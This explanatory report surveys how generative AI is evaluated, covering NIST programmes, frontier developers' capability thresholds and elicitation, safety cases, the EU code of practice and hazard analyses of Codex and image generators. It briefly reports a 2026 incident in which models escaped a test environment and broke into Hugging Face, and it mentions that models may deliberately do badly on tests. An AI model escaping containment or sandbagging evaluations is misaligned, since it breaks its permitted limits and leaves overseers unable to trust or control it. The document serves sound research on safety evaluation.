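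## The view that AI needs an evaluation science built on both disciplines

The accuracy of a failure rate depends on the record of what happened to users, and a hazard analysis needs someone to check that the controls work once the service is running. Weidinger and colleagues think generative AI lacks the system of tests, records and institutions that could provide such records and checks. They propose building this system, which they call an evaluation science, by borrowing from measurement science and from safety practice in fields such as aviation, car making and medicine.

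They use the word "science" deliberately. Evaluators would need theories that lead to testable hypotheses, instruments whose results are consistent and hold outside the test, and a habit of refining those instruments. They complain that AI developers tend to publish a fixed benchmark and expect it to be much less useful within a few months.

They draw three lessons from the history of other fields: metrics must apply to real use, evaluators must refine them repeatedly, and someone has to pay for lasting institutions. To show that evaluators had made little progress on the first lesson, they cite a December 2023 count in which fewer than 6% of generative AI evaluations considered how people interact with the system.

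Misinformation is their example of what a fuller evaluation would involve. An evaluator can judge from the model's output whether a claim is false, but needs a study with people to find out whether they believe it, and a study of the wider system to find out how it spreads. A benchmark of factual questions covers only whether claims are false.

Some of the same researchers have worked on different sides of this subject. Hanna Wallach and Angelina Wang co-wrote both this paper and the one arguing for the four-level measurement framework. Deborah Raji has written about AI safety with Dobbe, and Abigail Jacobs co-wrote both the measurement framework and the paper on disasters by Kroll and colleagues. The papers differ mostly on where to put effort first. Because they share authors, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between groups that had worked separately.

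### Thermometers, cars and vaccines

Early makers of thermometers had a circular problem. Instruments with different liquids gave different readings, even when marked at the same freezing and boiling points. To find out which was right, the makers needed to know the true temperature, which was what they were trying to measure. The historian and philosopher Hasok Chang, whom Weidinger and colleagues cite, has traced how scientists resolved this. In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault asked which kind of thermometer agreed best with others of its own kind. Mercury thermometers made from different sorts of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers agreed much more closely.

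Better readings and better theory then helped each other. In 1848 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed an absolute scale that came from thermodynamics and didn't depend on any particular liquid. (Weidinger and colleagues link the kelvin to quantum mechanics, which came decades later.)

This worked partly because water at a given pressure freezes at the same temperature every time, so people in different places could compare instruments. Evaluators of generative AI have no such fixed point for harmfulness or reasoning. They could keep copies of some open-weight models, which anyone can download, and run every new test on them, but that would show only how the tests relate to one another. Regnault's check is easier to copy. If two teams built separate tests of harmful advice from the same written definition and the tests ranked models differently, at least one would need work.

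Over the history of car safety, people changed what they measured. The industry first blamed drivers, which led to driving lessons, licences and laws against drink-driving. Accidents kept rising, so attention moved to seat belts and other features of the car, and to "crashworthiness", which made manufacturers responsible for how well their cars protected people in a crash. In Europe, the idea later widened to include protecting pedestrians and cyclists.

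The target could widen partly because road deaths were visible and people outside the car companies counted them. Police record a pedestrian's death whichever company made the car. Harm from generative AI often leaves no such record. In the discharge assistant example, the hospital would record the patient who went to bed with a fever as a case of sepsis, with no mention of a conversation with the assistant or a closed nurse line.

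Monitoring vaccines after approval can reveal harms that earlier tests missed. Reports to VAERS, the American database of adverse events after vaccination, helped reveal that Covid-19 vaccines sometimes caused myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle. Health officials then issued a warning and adjusted the recommended dosage for males aged 12 to 17, the group most affected.

A trial might not find such an effect. For example, if a side effect affects one young man in 10,000 and a trial includes 2,000 young men, the chance of seeing no cases is 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 82%. After a million doses, doctors should expect about 100 cases.

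The reports were useful because health workers and manufacturers were required to report, and because officials knew roughly how many people had received a dose and how common myocarditis was without vaccination. AI companies have one advantage over vaccine regulators because they can log every conversation, although they rarely learn what the user did next. The European Union's AI Act requires some developers to report serious incidents, but they can report only the incidents they learn about.

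### How use can correct the tests

Weidinger and colleagues want evaluators to compare what a test predicted with what happened in use, and then to change the test. There is a precedent in medicine, where an American database of device problems recorded failures that affected patients of particular races. These failures informed official guidance on whom to include in trials of later devices. For generative AI, their example is code that works but that users misunderstand and misapply. A developer that saw this happen could start testing whether its model's code is easy to read as well as whether it runs.

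With illustrative numbers, the loop would run like this for the discharge assistant:

1. Before release, the hospital tests the assistant on messages that describe warning signs. It fails to refer 2% of these patients to a nurse.
2. After release, a nurse reads a random sample of 2,000 real messages. She finds 100 with warning signs, and the assistant failed to refer nine of those patients. The 95% interval runs from roughly 5% to 16%, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap.
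3. She reads the nine conversations. In six of them the patient mentioned the symptom in passing, while asking about an appointment or a parking permit. The test had no messages like that.
4. The hospital adds some, fixes the assistant, runs the new test and takes another sample a few months later.

The last sample matters because the new test covers only the failures that the hospital has already seen.

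Some incidents require the hospital to change its service, because no new test message would help. The nurse might have found, for example, that the assistant correctly sent a patient to a line that was closed. An analyst who has drawn the control structure can tell which correction an incident needs. The loop therefore depends on both disciplines, even though Weidinger and colleagues describe it mainly as a way to improve metrics.

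Proponents of this view cite Clio, a tool that Anthropic introduced in December 2024, as a promising start on monitoring. Clio uses a language model to summarise and group users' conversations, so that analysts can see patterns without reading each one. Developers can use it to learn what people ask for and how they phrase it, which helps in writing realistic tests, but they can't use it to find out whether somebody who took the AI's advice came to harm.

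In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. PYMNTS reports that the incident strengthened calls for test environments that resemble real conditions more closely and give models fewer chances to manipulate the evaluation.

### What institutions had built by late 2026

Shared evaluation costs money. Weidinger and colleagues report that running HELM, a set of benchmarks from Stanford, on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in fees and took 20,000 hours on specialised chips. Researchers could run older benchmarks on a laptop in a few hours. Tests with human participants add to the cost, and governments have begun to pay for some of these costs.

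NIST's Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme comes closest to following the first lesson. Five organisations submitted seven applications to its pilot (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, 2025). Each application went through up to three kinds of test: a fixed set of prompts, red teaming, and field testing by people who used it for an ordinary task. The tasks were planning a meal, planning a trip and discussing a television series without giving away the plot.

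These harmless tasks stood in for more serious ones. For example, NIST (2025) uses plot spoilers as a substitute for private or dangerous information. That makes testing safe and cheap, but someone would still have to check whether an application that withholds spoilers also protects medical records. Even the spoiler and recipe tasks were hard to judge. In one set of 741 judgements about whether an application had broken a rule, the annotators couldn't decide in 111 cases (15%).

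NIST combines the results in a measurement tree, a method that *Branching Out* (2025) sets out for merging user feedback, expert annotation and benchmark results step by step. The pilot's example scores run up to 10, and higher scores mean more risk:

| Test | Application A, trip planner | Application B, television | Application C, meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
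| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

In the two rows that involve people, each score is the average of the annotators' score and the users' own. The trip planner's red-teaming score of 2.88 is the average of 3.52 and 2.24. The overall score is the worst of the three test scores. This is cautious, but it means the meal planner's overall score comes entirely from a short list of fixed prompts, one of which asks for hamburgers "the more raw, the better". Its developer could make the application much better for ordinary users without changing the overall score. NIST warns against comparing the columns because each covers a different application and task.

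Supporters of the measurement view would have a more basic objection, that NIST decided which questions counted as evidence of which property only after testing, whereas Wallach and colleagues would define the property first. In future evaluations, NIST intends to make that decision during design and to report how uncertainty carries through the tree. It published a planning manual for ARIA-style evaluations in September 2026. In *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, a NIST official told GovCIO Media & Research that a single number "is often insufficient" for systems this complex, which is a good reason to read the whole tree and not just the number at the top.

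AITE is the programme of secret tests that NIST launched in July 2026. Outsiders contribute the datasets and tasks, and developers submit models. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026), the programme opened with three tests and results from one model, and NIST hopes to reach hundreds. The first tests are for models that handle images as well as text, and cover quantum science, genomics and public safety video. PYMNTS reports that NIST warned against assuming that scores on so few tests predict performance in real applications.

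In August NIST also released *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft guide for organisations that want to design their own assessments. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. An organisation starts from its own objectives and, after four stages, arrives at a set of "Events" and "Tools" that produce data on the concepts it cares about. Comments on the draft closed on 6 October, so it is too early to know whether organisations will use it.

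These programmes also depend on politics. After an executive order of 29 September 2026, NIST began to replace "AI" with "super intelligence" in its public material, and on its *Information Technology Laboratory (ITL) SI Program* page it now credits the laboratory with more than 40 years of expertise in "SI-related research". The new term is no more precise than "general intelligence", which Weidinger and colleagues had complained was too vague a target for evaluators.

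The main international body, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, also changed its name, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Ten members, including the European Union, Japan, Kenya and the United States, had set it up in November 2024. A UK government press release, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, links the new name to a renewed focus on the science of evaluation. Britain coordinates the network. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes a 2026 meeting in Seoul that coincided with the network's first guidance document.

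*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) asks outside evaluators to decide why they are testing, define the construct precisely and justify their choice of tasks. It also warns that automatic grading pushes evaluators towards whatever a machine can easily score, and it recommends checking the grader against human judgements. This advice fits measurement science, but the guidance does not cover red teaming, AI agents, studies of how much a model helps people carry out a task, or the interpretation of results.

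By late 2026 the institutions had made more progress on measurement than on monitoring. None of these programmes collects reports of harm from users the way VAERS does. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still describes AI evaluation as an immature field.

### Whether the comparison with drugs and cars holds

A drug company seeks approval for particular conditions, and a car mostly carries people along roads, but a general-purpose chatbot has no comparable list of uses. Cars and drugs also change slowly enough for a test result to stay relevant for years, whereas an AI company may replace its model several times a year. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) accepts clinical trials and aviation as useful examples but calls the analogies imperfect for similar reasons: fast progress keeps changing what an audit before release must assess, and people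 disagree more about what to measure than about an airworthiness standard.

Weidinger and colleagues anticipate the point about uses, noting that other technologies also have unforeseen uses. Doctors prescribe drugs for purposes that no trial covered, and people use personal computers for things their makers never imagined. They concede that generative AI differs because developers deliberately leave it open-ended. They conclude that evaluators should study how systems behave in particular settings, starting with those where mistakes are most dangerous, such as medicine, law, education and finance. They also argue that the special difficulties of generative AI make an evaluation science more necessary.

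That is a good answer for the hospital, which knows what its assistant is for and can test it accordingly. It helps the developer of the underlying model less, because testing a few dangerous settings reveals little about the rest. The pace of change is a harder problem. If a hospital needs six months to collect enough monitoring data, the developer may withdraw the model before then. The hospital could run the improved test on the replacement, but it would have to start counting failures again.

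The biggest difference between NIST and the regulators of drugs and cars is legal power. The US Food and Drug Administration can keep a drug off the market, and the American road safety agency's monitoring led to recalls of millions of defective vehicles and tires by the early 1980s. Ralph Nader, who campaigned for the 1966 law behind that agency, gave much of the credit for safer cars to the enforcement of government standards. The agency later estimated that 613,501 lives were saved between 1960 and 2012, although that period begins before the law and better testing accounts for only part of the total. NIST's programmes, by contrast, are voluntary. ARIA is not a certification scheme, and a good result in AITE is not a government endorsement.

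Weidinger and colleagues recognise that institutions matter, but they say more about funding, tools and documentation than about who could stop a release. Legal power also doesn't guarantee that a regulator will stop an unsafe product. American aviation regulators had ample legal power when they accepted Boeing's evidence about the 737 MAX.

The history suggests that testing can begin before regulators have legal powers. In 1902 Harvey Wiley, a chemist at the Department of Agriculture, began experiments in which volunteers known as the "Poison Squad" ate suspect food additives. The experiments helped win support for the first federal food and drug law in 1906, though Weidinger and colleagues mistakenly credit them to the Food and Drug Administration after a 1938 law. For now, large buyers of AI may be able to demand more from developers than NIST can. A hospital group could refuse to buy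 a model unless the developer gave notice of every change and shared reports of harm from other hospitals.

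## How test results are used to decide whether a system is safe enough

NIST can't stop a company from releasing a model, so frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, mostly decide for themselves when a model is safe enough. They test the model for certain dangerous capabilities and add safeguards when it reaches a capability level they defined in advance.

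The policies described in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* typically require tests during training, before release and afterwards, and set conditions for halting if the safeguards aren't good enough. In February 2026, Anthropic weakened its version of the halting commitment by dropping a pledge to pause development when it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

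### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold describes something a model could do that would make severe harm much more likely. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet European and Californian rules, covers cyber attacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model. It has three tiers for cyber attacks. A tier 1 model helps about as much as public sources do, or assists with known methods. A tier 2 model removes bottlenecks, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A tier 3 model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Tiers 2 and 3 correspond to "High" and "Critical" in the company's older Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) still describes as the foundation of its approach.

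The decision also depends on the baseline. For biological and chemical weapons, a model reaches OpenAI's tier 2 if it gives a novice meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. If OpenAI instead compared each model with the best tools available at the time, each new model might add too little to cross the threshold, even if the additions together were large.

The case for this approach is that a system that can't cause a harm needs no further argument about that harm. If a model can't help anyone make a nerve agent, it doesn't matter whether its filters work, whether users lie about their purposes or whether a thief copies it. Researchers call this an inability argument. It also partly addresses engineers' objection that safety is a property of the whole system. This is very convenient for a developer with thousands of customers, because a component that can't do something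 dangerous in any arrangement is safe in that respect wherever a customer installs it, provided the tests allowed for the tools that customers might add.

The argument works only for harms that require an unusual capability, and the invented hospital-discharge assistant could injure a patient with one ordinary sentence. Its failures might also be too small to count as severe harm. OpenAI's examples of severe harm are more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident, and one death a year in each of a hundred hospitals wouldn't obviously qualify. A developer could fairly reply that hospitals and their regulators should deal with those deaths. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) similarly leaves out companies that build products on another company's model.

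### From "the test did not show it" to "the system cannot do it"

An inability argument concludes that a model cannot do something dangerous. It has two premises: that the model would succeed at a certain test if it had the dangerous ability, and that it did not succeed. The conclusion follows logically from these premises, so any weakness is in the premises themselves, usually the first.

Developers can rarely test for a harm directly, so they use a substitute task. Failure on the substitute is informative only if the substitute is no harder than the harmful task. A model that can't plan the synthesis of a harmless, well-documented compound probably can't guide a novice through making a difficult and dangerous one. Success at the easier task is much weaker evidence that the model can do the harder one. OpenAI therefore treats some of its tests as helping to rule out that a model has reached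 a threshold, but not as establishing that it has.

Testers must also draw out the model's full abilities, for example with better instructions, software tools, more computing time or extra training. This is called elicitation. The number of attempts can also affect the result. A model that succeeds at a task 20% of the time has about a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared developers' practices and found reports of flexible computing limits in cyber tests and of results from five attempts in weapons tests.

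How much a negative test result lowers the chance that a model has a dangerous capability depends on how reliably the test would reveal it. Suppose experts think there is a 20% chance that a model has the capability, and the test never gives a false alarm. If the test would reveal the capability 90% of the time, a negative result lowers the chance to 0.02/(0.02 + 0.80), or about 2%. If weak elicitation means the test would reveal it only half the time, the same published result lowers the chance only to 0.10/(0.10 + 0.80), or about 11%.

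How much elicitation is enough depends on who might misuse the model, because a novice with a chat window and a skilled team with months to work could get very different results. A refusal doesn't show that the model is unable to do a task, since someone may find a way round it, so evaluators need a version of the model with as few safeguards as possible. Poor results also don't show inability if the model deliberately does badly on the test.

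Better techniques for eliciting a model's capabilities may also appear after release, so OpenAI treats the results of a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do. That is sensible, but an inability argument needs an upper bound, because it has to show what the model can't do.

Developers use a safety margin to allow for better tools that could raise a system's score after testing. For example, if a score of 60% on some test would indicate real danger, and better tools have raised scores by up to 15 points in the past, the developer could act at 45%. This margin assumes that the next improvement will be no larger than earlier ones.

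### What developers do when they can't tell

As models improve, they pass more of the substitute tasks, until no evidence remains that they lack the capability. OpenAI responds with precautionary classification, which means treating a model as having crossed a threshold when the company can't rule this out, even without direct evidence. The coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, launched in February 2026, was the first that OpenAI treated as "High" in cyber security on this basis, according to its system card (the document that describes the model's tests and safeguards).

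In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached "Critical". It paused any internal work on Astra if the work didn't meet stronger controls. On 1 September it classed Astra as Critical, and two days later it began releasing the model but restricted the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

Precaution is reasonable when a missed danger would do far more harm than a false alarm. But it makes the label less informative, because "High as a precaution" could describe a model just over the line or one well below it. Precaution also changes what the developer has to prove. Because OpenAI could no longer argue that Astra was unable to carry out serious attacks, it had to argue that its filters, access rules and monitoring, which are parts of a system run by people, would prevent them.

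Anthropic's judgement about Claude Mythos 5 shows how much can depend on a threshold's wording. The June 2026 system card says that the model, without safeguards, "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic nevertheless judged that it had not crossed CB-2, the company's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. These are compatible because significant help with a weapon may still fall short of what the threshold describes. A reader who knew only that the model was below CB-2 would not know that it could provide significant help.

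A developer can also compare a new model with one it has already assessed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 notes that the model has no new concerning alignment properties and is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, whose alignment risk Anthropic had judged very low. This comparison saves work, but a model that is weaker on average could still be better at the one skill that matters for a particular harm.

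Decisions about whether a model is safe enough can sometimes differ between configurations of the same model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as two configurations of one model. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in fields such as biology and cyber security. Anthropic's decision therefore concerned the model together with its safeguards and users, although the capability tests measured only the model.

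### What the European code of practice requires

The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) turns much of this practice into written duties for companies whose models pose "systemic risk". AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) puts the cut-off at 10²⁵ computing operations in training, which covered all the leading models at the time. Companies choose whether to sign the code. They can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, though following it isn't conclusive proof.

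The code requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means the results are sound within the test setting. A developer might demonstrate it with large enough samples, significance tests, repeated runs under different conditions and checks that the answers weren't in the training data. These standards are higher than those of most published benchmarks. Few of the benchmarks Bean and colleagues reviewed came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. Developers must also give the European AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can examine the model's responses as well as its scores.

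Elicitation must match both what the misusers in each risk scenario could achieve and the tools and software that ordinary customers are likely to use. Independent evaluators must normally test the model too. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises two exceptions: the model has already been proven as safe as a comparable one, or the developer can't find qualified evaluators after a reasonable effort.

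The first exception applies only if the new model scores no higher than the older model on every relevant benchmark, within a negligible margin, and the developer foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.

For risk modelling, the code calls for developers to write scenarios for each risk, trace how the harm could happen, and estimate its probability and severity. The estimate can be a number or a phrase such as "probability: unlikely". Two developers might both write "unlikely" when one means 1 in 20 and the other 1 in 2,000, so estimates from different companies may not be comparable.

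The rules set out a procedure for deciding whether risks are acceptable, but the developer proposes the criteria. It must normally define measurable tiers based on capabilities, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. It must also add a safety margin to allow for weak elicitation, later improvements and people getting around safeguards. It may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable, and it must explain to the AI Office why, and what conditions would invalidate that justification.

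The code also covers models, not AI systems, although developers have to consider the software that customers might reasonably be expected to put a model in. The hospital could buy a model that satisfied the code and still connect it to an unstaffed nurse line.

### Safety cases

The justification that the code requires is close to a safety case. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), British nuclear regulators formally introduced safety cases in 1965. Frontier developers have since adopted the idea. A safety case needs a claim, evidence, an argument that connects the two, and a record of doubts. For example, the claim might be that a model can't help a novice carry out a new kind of cyber attack, and the evidence might be its failures on a set of tests. The argument would explain why those tests were easier than a real attack and why the elicitation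 was good enough. One doubt might be that a new tool could raise the scores.

People often leave out the argument for why test results support a safety claim. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published template in which the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyber attack rests directly on evidence. Without that argument, a reviewer can check that the model failed the tests but has no reasoning to examine for why those failures mean it is harmless.

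Their larger criticism is that frontier safety cases rely too heavily on tests near the time of release. Aircraft engineers test engines by firing birds into them, but they also base their judgment that an engine is safe on the design decisions that made it likely to survive. On this view, a developer should first try to eliminate a hazard, perhaps by removing dangerous material from the training data. If it can't, it should reduce the probability or severity of the harm, for instance by training the model to refuse requests and limiting who can use it. Some risk will remain, and a named person has to accept it or pay for more precautions.

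British safety law gives that person a test, the "as low as reasonably practicable" principle that Ashmore relied on. It requires the organisation to take a further precaution unless its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The test doesn't help much with catastrophes so severe that even a tiny probability seems to make the risk infinite, although Feakins and colleagues think it helps. If the risk were infinite, no cost would be disproportionate, and the developer could never release anything. Somebody has to put a finite value on the harm or decide what probability is tolerable.

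A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 an RAF Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but the official Nimrod Review of 2009 found that the people responsible for it had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubts that safety cases would help frontier developers think clearly, and would rather developers concentrated on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence throughout development.

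In September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring frontier developers to produce safety cases. A legal duty would make safety cases more common, but they would be useful only if reviewers had the expertise and authority to reject bad ones.

### A short safety case for the hospital-discharge assistant

For example, a hospital wants to claim that when a patient at home tells its AI assistant about warning signs, a clinician will find out in time to act. The hospital has already improved the assistant's referrals and connected the assistant to the telephone system, so patients get the on-call doctor's number when no nurse is on duty.

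| Premise | Support | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital knows the main ways in which such a patient could go unnoticed | Hazard analysis: analysts traced who controls each part of the service and what they find out | They may have left someone out |
| The assistant refers at least 98% of these patients | Measurement: nurses checked 1,000 real messages with warning signs and found 10 missed referrals | Patients from a new ward may describe symptoms differently |
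| Referred patients get the number of someone on duty | Hazard analysis revealed the closed nurse line, and measurement showed that the new signal worked in 300 tests out of 300 | A new telephone supplier may disconnect the signal |
| A doctor rings any referred patient who hasn't spoken to a clinician within 30 minutes | Hazard analysis showed the need for a separate list of patients, and measurement comes from the times of the calls | The doctor may be busy with an emergency |
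| Nobody changes the model, its instructions or the nurse line's hours without a review | Hazard analysis: managers need the digital team's confirmation | Managers may bypass the rule when they are short of staff |

The second premise depends on measurement, because a diagram of the service can't show how often referrals are missed. Ten missed referrals in 1,000 give a 95% interval of about 0.5% to 1.8% for the miss rate. The upper limit is slightly below 2%, so the result just supports the figure of 98%.

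Writing the premises down also shows that they could all be true and the claim still be false for some patients. The doctor rings only patients whom the assistant has referred, so nothing in the table protects those it misses. If the hospital receives 200,000 messages a year and 5% describe warning signs, the assistant will miss about 100 of those 10,000 messages, or perhaps 180 if its miss rate is at the top of the interval.

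Keeping the nurse line's number permanently on the screen would cost the hospital almost nothing, so under the British test it should do this at once. Having a nurse ring every patient on the second day at home would cost a lot, so to decide on that, managers need to know how many missed patients the calls would find and how serious their conditions would be. They should also find out how often patients went unnoticed before the assistant existed, because withdrawing it might leave more patients without help.

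The model developer's tests for weapons and cyber attacks don't appear anywhere in the table, since none of the premises depends on them.

### Whether developers search for hazards systematically

A safety case can deal convincingly with every hazard on its list and still omit a serious one. Mylius argued in 2025 that frontier developers had no good protection against such omissions. Their frameworks mentioned expert workshops, internal discussions and forecasting, but none described a systematic method for identifying hazards. Without one, he wrote, nobody can be highly confident that the list is complete.

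The frameworks have changed since then, though perhaps not by much. The EU code now requires a "structured process" in which developers list possible risks from broad types such as public health and fundamental rights, analyse each one, and add four risks that the code specifies. It also requires open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, but not STPA or any other established form of hazard analysis.

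OpenAI's 2026 framework refers to "a variety of structured processes" without naming a method. It covers the same four risks that the code specifies and defines cyber risk in almost the same words. OpenAI may well have considered many other risks and rejected them for good reasons, but outsiders can't check this from the framework.

Mylius anticipates most of the objections developers might raise. They might say they should concentrate on a few catastrophic threats instead of listing everything that could go wrong. He accepts this, and answers that analysts can restrict STPA to the losses that matter most. Developers might also object that a formal method would slow down a fast-moving company. He thinks the effort should be proportional to the possible harm, and that much of the analysis could be reused for later models. Finally, they might say that existing discussions already find the important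 hazards. That may be true, but a company can't demonstrate it without some way of checking what the discussions missed.

Mylius's demonstration is of limited help on this point because he took his 18 hazards from a threat model that he assumed already existed, rather than using STPA to find them. STPA did help him find ways the hazards could arise, such as security staff lacking the authority to shut down an agent when research managers object. Feakins and colleagues likewise begin their worked case with two hazards already familiar to AI safety researchers, deceptive models and help with weapons.

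Finding the causes is still valuable, because people can know about a danger and fail to see how it will arise. Kroll and colleagues describe an American healthcare model that used the cost of patients' past care to estimate how ill they were. Its developers were explicitly concerned about bias, but they missed how this measure would introduce it. Less had been spent on Black patients for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs.

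A small trial could test this disagreement. Mylius suggests that a company assign one or two people to analyse a single threat with STPA and compare their findings with its existing list. People who already work in system safety would need a few weeks' training first. If they found serious new scenarios, the company would have reason to extend the method to other threats. If they found nothing its experts hadn't already raised, the argument that existing discussions are enough would be much more convincing.

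## Whether open-ended outputs can be fully specified, sampled or scored

Analysts can look for gaps in a list of hazards only if they know what the system is for, and evaluators can draw a fair sample of test questions only if they know what people will ask. For a general-purpose model, nobody fully knows either. Some researchers would restrict each system to a stated use, while others would measure a model's general abilities and use them to predict its performance on untested tasks.

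### Why both disciplines have trouble

A 20-word message from a vocabulary of 1,000 words could take 1,000²⁰ forms, a 1 followed by 60 zeros, so nobody can test them all. Sampling can overcome the problem of size. A pollster, for example, can learn a lot about millions of voters from a thousand of them, because the pollster knows who the voters are and can give each one a known chance of selection. The hospital in the invented example can sample its discharge assistant's logs in a similar way, but the developer of the underlying model can't do this for all the model's tasks, because they include ones that customers haven't thought of yet. If one evaluator samples homework questions and finds errors in 2% of the answers, and another samples legal letters and finds errors in 9%, both figures can be right, but neither is the error rate for the model as a whole.

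Safety engineers usually recognise a failure as a departure from what a component is supposed to do. An altimeter that shows the wrong height has failed, but an image generator asked for "a lonely house" has no single correct output. Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues (2022) likewise argue in *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* that assessing the code a model writes is pointless without a specification to compare it with, and that requests in ordinary English are often ambiguous.

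Randomness adds to the difficulty, because the same message can get a good reply one time and a dangerous one the next. Evaluators can repeat each question and average the results, but engineers have a harder problem, because they need to reproduce a fault before they can fix it. If the assistant answers a message dangerously 5% of the time, then by the 3/n rule a tester needs about 60 attempts to be 95% sure of seeing a dangerous reply at least once, and as many clean replies after a repair to show that the rate has fallen below 5%. Weidinger and colleagues add that engineers struggle to trace an output back to a choice about the training data, the model or the interface, so even someone who has seen the dangerous reply may not know what to change.

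### A hazard analysis of a code generator

Khlaaf and colleagues did their hazard analysis at OpenAI on Codex, an early model the company had trained further on public code. A traditional hazard analysis assumes that engineers already know roughly what a system can do and how it fails. Nobody knew this about Codex, so the team tested its abilities first. It coped with relationships between two or three variables but struggled with four or more, and it was poor at writing programs that run several processes at once. A single word in the request often determined whether the code was right.

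They then gave each hazard a severity from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor) and a likelihood from A (frequent) to E (improbable). They had to write new severity definitions because the standard ones don't cover losses such as discrimination or manipulation. They had too little data to calculate most of the likelihoods, so they relied on judgement informed by the tests.

One hazard was that Codex would add more bugs when a programmer's code already contained some. Khlaaf and colleagues rated this 2B, which the scheme treats as unacceptable, but expected controls such as security tools to reduce it to 2C, which senior managers may accept. Another hazard was that Codex would help someone build a weapons system. They rated this 1E, catastrophic but improbable, because Codex couldn't yet write code for anything beyond small, tightly specified problems.

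The method therefore gives little information about hazards that depend on abilities a model doesn't have yet. Khlaaf and colleagues recognised this and recommended continuous evaluation. Less than four years later, OpenAI was treating GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" in cyber security. The scheme also handled some controls oddly. Limits on the number of requests and the kinds of code Codex could write moved the weapons hazard from 1E to 3E, although such limits would seem to reduce the likelihood of deaths, not their severity.

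### Hazard analyses of image generators

In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) applied both FMEA and STPA to text-to-image models. They gathered information from workshops with 15 artists and interviews with eight people who had developed or evaluated such models. The lead author then carried out six analyses, one with each method at each of three stages, and spent 10 to 12 hours on each analysis.

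| Stage | Failure modes (FMEA) | Unsafe control actions (STPA) | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing the training data | 22 | 22 | A filter for non-English text removes new English words (both methods) |
| Combining the model with filters | 14 | 16 | The safety team doesn't design a new filter in time for the launch (STPA) |
| An artist's use of the product | 11 | 9 | The client explains too late what a video is for (STPA) |

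The first example matters because new words often come from marginalised groups, so artists from those groups might find that the product can't draw what they describe. FMEA went through the filtering steps one at a time and left out the people who decide on the filters, so it missed problems between teams, such as a safety team sending its requirements for the training data too late to be used.

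Neither analysis covered the model's internals, because its architecture is hard to break into components or draw as a control structure. Rismani and colleagues see an advantage in finding hazards without knowing the model's details. But their list would be the same for a model that often produces sexual images from innocent prompts and one that almost never does, so someone would have to measure the difference. The researchers compared their findings with published research, and acknowledge that it is hard to validate a list of failures that haven't happened yet.

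Starting the analysis required choosing a specific use, in this case a filmmaker preparing a storyboard for a client. Even then, one outcome was hard to classify. An artist might select an image that could harm some viewers, and whether this is a failure depends on the artist's intent, since some artists mean to provoke.

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, adapted STPA itself. Their guideline is called Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems, or PHASE. It came from case studies of a Dutch algorithm that predicts sepsis in premature babies, a Canadian system that learns how much insulin to inject, and image generators for storyboards. It makes several changes:

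- Opacity: developers have little view of what a model has learned or control over it, so analysts draw the system's boundary around the work of developing and using the model.
- Uncertain capability: analysts look for ways in which retraining, updates or new uses could give a system abilities that its safeguards don't cover.
- Complex outputs: "use of the demo" was too vague a boundary to show who could control a hazard, so the analysis covered the creation and publication of one particular storyboard.
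- Changing roles: a sepsis alert is only advice if doctors may ignore it, but it becomes a controller if the hospital requires them to act on it.

The changes are sensible, but the case studies didn't compare PHASE with ordinary STPA on the same systems, so they can't show that PHASE finds more hazards. None of the three systems was an AI agent. The guideline is a reminder that new abilities may appear, but analysts can't use it to predict which ones.

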